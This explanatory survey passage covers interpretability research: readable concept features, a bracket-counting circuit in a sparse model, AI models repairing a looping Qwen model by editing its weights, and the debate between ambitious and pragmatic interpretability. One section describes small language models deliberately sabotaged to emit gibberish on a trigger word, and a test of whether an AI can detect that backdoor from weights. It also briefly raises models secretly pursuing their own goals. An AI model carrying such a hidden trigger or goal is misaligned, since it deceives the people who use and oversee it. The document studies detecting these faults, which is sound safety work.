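Another experiment tested whether the readable part of a concept affects the answer more than the rest does. The researchers estimated each concept's direction from prompts that implied it in different ways, then split that direction into a readable part, made of word directions, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers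 prevented the swap from changing the readable part in later layers.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and reasoning, because the answer changes to fit the meaning of the new step. But the swaps change what the model reasons about, not the operation it performs. When "ant" replaces "spider", the model still looks up the number of legs. The swaps therefore support the existence of readable intermediate results, but do not identify a feature for inference or checking. They also show that the model does not always use a readable feature. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was active whether it had to continue the text or name an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

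Removing the ten most active word directions at each token, across enough layers, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. It hardly affected tasks such as judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. On GSM8K, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model keep intermediate results in the text instead of internally.

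## What can be done with a circuit one can read

Reading a circuit lets people see whether the model uses a bad method. The bracket counter in one of the weight-sparse models is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and it gives wrong answers on long lists. Such a diagnosis should help with repairs. In late 2026, however, an AI model and a standard training method each repaired a fault in an ordinary dense model, so it is less clear how much repair depends on readable internals.

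### A bracket counter that takes an average

The model's task is to close a list in Python. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs two. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that chooses between them in three steps:

1. The vector for an opening bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream, which mark that position as a bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these entries into one signal. Its query is close to zero, so it attends almost equally to every token and writes the average of the signal over all the text so far. The model treats the size of this average as the depth of nesting.
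3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. By default, its attention goes to a "sink" that adds nothing to the answer. If the average is high enough, the attention moves to the text, and the head raises the score of two closing brackets. The sink therefore acts as a threshold.

The table works through this procedure with invented numbers. The signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.1.

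| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| The same flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 25 | 0.16 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the model made both. They confirmed the long-list error in the unpruned model, where the error closely followed the size of the averaged signal.

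Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so the flaw is not specific to sparse training. The dense models may not average brackets in the same way, since different procedures can produce the same error, but reading the sparse model still led the researchers to a weakness in dense ones. The sparse model had learned a poor procedure despite its sparse weights, which only made the procedure visible.

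In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 0.01 would correct the long nested list, but the circuit would then treat the flat list as nested. No single threshold works, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Multiplying the average by the number of tokens would recover the count, 0.02 × 100 = 2. But that count would still include the brackets in the comment, so the model would also need a way to ignore brackets outside the current list. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict mistakes but did not correct them.

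### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a model from looping

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to say what those networks did, repair them, or write new ones. They call this weight-space programming. Takehi published the work as a blog post on 2 November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

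One of the networks was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could inspect and change the weights in a Python session and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times, but it could not use gradients. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

Astra traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream, then changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of these layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model.

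Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals and found that the change almost exactly follows

*W′* = *W* − 6*uu*ᵀ*W*

where *W* holds the output weights of the 64 neurons in one layer and *u* is the direction, with length 1. If a neuron originally added 0.1 along *u*, it now adds 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The edit therefore reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong, while leaving whatever the neurons write at right angles to *u* unchanged.

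Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores that the MIT team reported:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a dense model, so this kind of repair does not require sparse weights or orthogonal features. Astra described the fault using a single direction, much as researchers do with features, but it found that direction in weights from ordinary training.

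### What the repair restored

The MIT team's control suggests that the edit removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model any mathematics. The team gave Astra the same task with Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The best result on MATH-500 was 7.7%, up from 6.8%. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes did not come from one local problem that an edit could remove.

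Turning off Qwen3.5-0.8B's separate thinking stage also recovers much of the lost accuracy. Syed found that the unedited model then solves 41.0% of MATH-500. The edited model solved 48.1%, but under different test conditions, so the seven-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the repair added.

The edit's side effects seem small. With thinking switched off, it lowered the MATH-500 score from 41.0% to 37.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. It raised the GSM8K score from 55.5% to 57.3% and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 34.1% to 36.6%. These tests would not detect damage to rarer abilities.

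Kundu repeated the repair with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra. With 10, 25 and 50 runs on practice problems, Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% respectively. Editing Gemma 3 270M again did not help. The replication confirms that a capable AI model can stop the loops without gradients, but all of Claude's edits acted on the model's output, whereas Astra had changed a direction in the middle layers.

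Claude changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking stage. It also rescaled the final normalization step, which evens out the next-token probabilities, as raising the sampling temperature does. For example, if one of two tokens scores 2 points higher than the other, the model chooses it 88% of the time. Halving both scores reduces this to 73%, so the model is less likely to keep choosing the same continuation.

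Kundu tested the rescaling alone, and it raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. This increase was about a third of the total gain, and the rescaling also accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. A user could presumably get the same benefit by adjusting the temperature setting, without changing the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit of the MIT result by Curtis Pyke, which found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

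The two repairs show why a higher score is weak evidence that someone has found the cause of a fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit may come from search rather than understanding, and both AI models could test their ideas on practice problems as they worked. A loop may also have several causes, or an edit may be able to break it in several places. Astra has the stronger case for having found a cause, because the signal it changed is related to the looping. Syed found that this signal was 40–56% stronger on text where the model loops than on text where it finishes.

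### The same repair by fine-tuning

The MIT team did not compare Astra's edit with ordinary training on a similarly small number of weights, so Syed did. The training examples were the model's own correct answers to practice problems, written with thinking switched off and then converted to the thinking format. Syed calculated which weights had the largest gradients on these examples and trained only those.

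With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Fifty examples and about two minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough for most of the gain, though Syed drew the examples from a larger pool that took almost an hour to generate.

The location of the trained weights mattered when there were few of them. Training 1,398 weights in random positions gave only 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions gave 43.4%, about as good as the positions with the largest gradients. Training that many weights can therefore fix the problem almost anywhere in the model, so Astra's small edit, 0.016% of the model, does not show that it located the fault precisely.

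Syed then found that 64% of the weights in the 1,398-weight edit carry the output of four channels in the first three layers. Each channel has almost the same value at every token. If that value is close to 2, for example, and training increases the channel's weight to some entry of the residual stream by 0.1, the edit adds about 0.2 to that entry at every token. Qwen's layers have no built-in constants (biases), so training used these channels to create one.

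An edit of this kind is a steering vector stored in the weights. Syed tested this by training only those four channels and then replacing the edit with three fixed vectors added to the original model. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8%, the edit 42.7% and the original model 11.5%. The analysis came after gradient training had already made the repair, and it explains only part of the 1,398-weight edit. The weights outside the four channels also helped, and on their own they raised the score more than the weights inside did.

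With the MIT team's longer limit, Astra's edit did better than any of the fine-tuned ones. An answer counts as correct in this table only if the model finished it.

| Edit | Weights changed | Correct on MATH-500 | Reached the token limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 131,072 | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Fine-tuned, small | 1,398 | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Fine-tuned, large | 139,750 | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
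| Fine-tuned, large, at half strength | 139,750 | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra plus the line above | 270,764 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's advantage depends on long answers. If the model has to finish within 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scores 6.7% and the small fine-tuned edit scores 39.5%. Of the answers the model finishes, 76.8% are correct with Astra's edit and 52.2% with the small fine-tuned one. Part of that difference could be because the model finishes fewer answers with Astra's edit, and those may be answers to easier problems.

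Combining the edits raised accuracy by 10 points over Astra's alone and halved the number of tokens. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while the weakened fine-tuned edit makes the model stop once it is done. The experiment does not test that explanation directly, but shows that the two methods had different effects.

Astra's edit may also apply more widely. With thinking on, the original model finished its thinking on 61 of 164 HumanEval problems. Astra's edit raised this to 105, while the large fine-tuned edit lowered it to 36. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, so including some code might have helped.

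### How much an AI model can read from weights

In a three-day project, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, tested the MIT team's claims that Astra can write small networks and read what other networks do. They did not rerun the Qwen repair.

The networks that Astra writes have clean internals. One that plays the video game Breakout has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, and uses 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Its neurons track the ball, predict where it will land and move the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to each translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested.

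How readable a network was again did not depend on how well it played. Astra and Claude also produced exact translations of Breakout networks made by two older AI models. Those networks scored 14 and 1, while Astra's scored about 500. The translations reproduced the weaker networks' flaws.

Writing a network this way works when a short set of rules can do the task. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that recognize handwritten digits, the networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A trained network of the same design reached 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%. Every AI model also got higher game scores by writing a strategy as a program than by writing it as weights. So these networks don't show that clean internals improve performance.

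Reading an ordinarily trained network was harder. Astra and Claude each examined the four game-playing networks from the original test three times. They named the right game every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the first layer of such a network is almost a map of the board, and a person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. When the researchers trained networks on less familiar games, Astra recovered the layout but usually missed the rules. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it.

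Some correct answers may also be guesses. In Kundu's replication, Claude had to name the language of the text that each of three small models was trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model was trained on Python code and another on romanized Japanese.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could tell from weights alone which of two small language models had been sabotaged. In each pair they trained, one model produced gibberish whenever it saw a trigger word. When the sabotage was part of training from the start, Astra identified the right model in all 10 runs. When they added it afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra never found the trigger word or correctly described the behaviour.

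*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) finds similar limits across 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. It concludes that the best AI agents can read small networks and write working game-like control policies, but cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. The Qwen repair may have been unusually easy, because the fault was obvious from the output and several changes could stop it.

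### Sparse features and simpler tools

A simple tool is usually the better choice for a fault that people can already recognize. A linear probe needs only labelled examples and a short training run, and it classified text slightly better than a sparse autoencoder in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests. Simple baselines also steered models better than sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*, and the Qwen results show that a little fine-tuning can do a lot.

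Sparse features are sometimes better for steering. Fang and colleagues steered a model's reasoning strategy more successfully with them than with ordinary steering vectors, but finding the right features took considerable work.

Sparse parts have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Training a probe, steering vector or fine-tuned model requires examples of the fault. Gao and colleagues had no particular reason to collect very long lists or comments with unmatched brackets until they read the bracket circuit. A larger set of ordinary tests might also have revealed the errors on these inputs, but it would not have shown that both came from the same average.

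Unexpected clues can also mislead. In the sabotage test, Astra noticed that several rare tokens had vectors that were trained in the sabotaged model but untouched in the clean one, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think they were probably left over from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. The tokens did distinguish the sabotaged model from the clean one, but removing them as a repair would probably have left the real trigger in place.

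The bracket counter would be good for comparing repair methods directly. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on long nested lists, and edit the circuit in another copy so that it counts brackets only within the current list. They would then test both copies on even longer lists and on misleading comments. Fine-tuning might fix only the lengths in the training data, or it might lead the model to a better procedure. If the circuit edit passed both tests without using examples of either, that would be evidence that a readable mechanism allows more reliable repairs.

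### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree more broadly about how much effort to put into readable mechanisms. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of how a model works, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful safety measures and judges progress by results on specific tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, argued for opposite sides in December 2025.

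The DeepMind team argues that researchers should start with a concrete safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. This guards against spending years on explanations that are interesting but don't help anyone. The looping model is evidence for the team's view, because someone who only wanted it to finish its answers could have switched off thinking or trained a few hundred weights without learning anything about layers 15 and 19.

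Gao argues for trying to understand networks fully, partly because people may not be able to tell from a model's behaviour which of several explanations is correct, such as whether it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The bracket counter is a harmless example. On short lists, a model that counts brackets and one that averages them can give the same answers, so a high score does not show which method the model uses. People can tell the two methods apart only by testing longer lists or reading the circuit.

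Both approaches can fail. A pragmatic researcher may choose a task that leaves out the dangerous cases, so good results would be falsely reassuring. An ambitious one may never manage to interpret the models that matter. Gao and colleagues accept that they cannot interpret a whole frontier model with their method, but hope that small sparse models contain patterns of computation that also occur in large dense ones. The long-list error is encouraging because it also occurred in dense models, but those models were small too.

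Gao and colleagues also suggest connecting a sparse model to a frontier model and training the sparse model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. The aim would still be to understand a mechanism in detail, but only for behaviour that matters for safety. This would need less compute than explaining everything the frontier model does, though the sparse model could miss parts of the mechanism that are active only on other text.

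AI agents could reduce the human labor that the ambitious approach requires by doing the repetitive work of inspecting features and circuits. Goworek and colleagues see this as a promising use even if the agents are no better at it than people. They cite DeepMind's Neel Nanda, who described Astra's results as surprisingly capable but familiar interpretability research. But Astra also confidently described the wrong trigger, so researchers would still have to test what the agents report.
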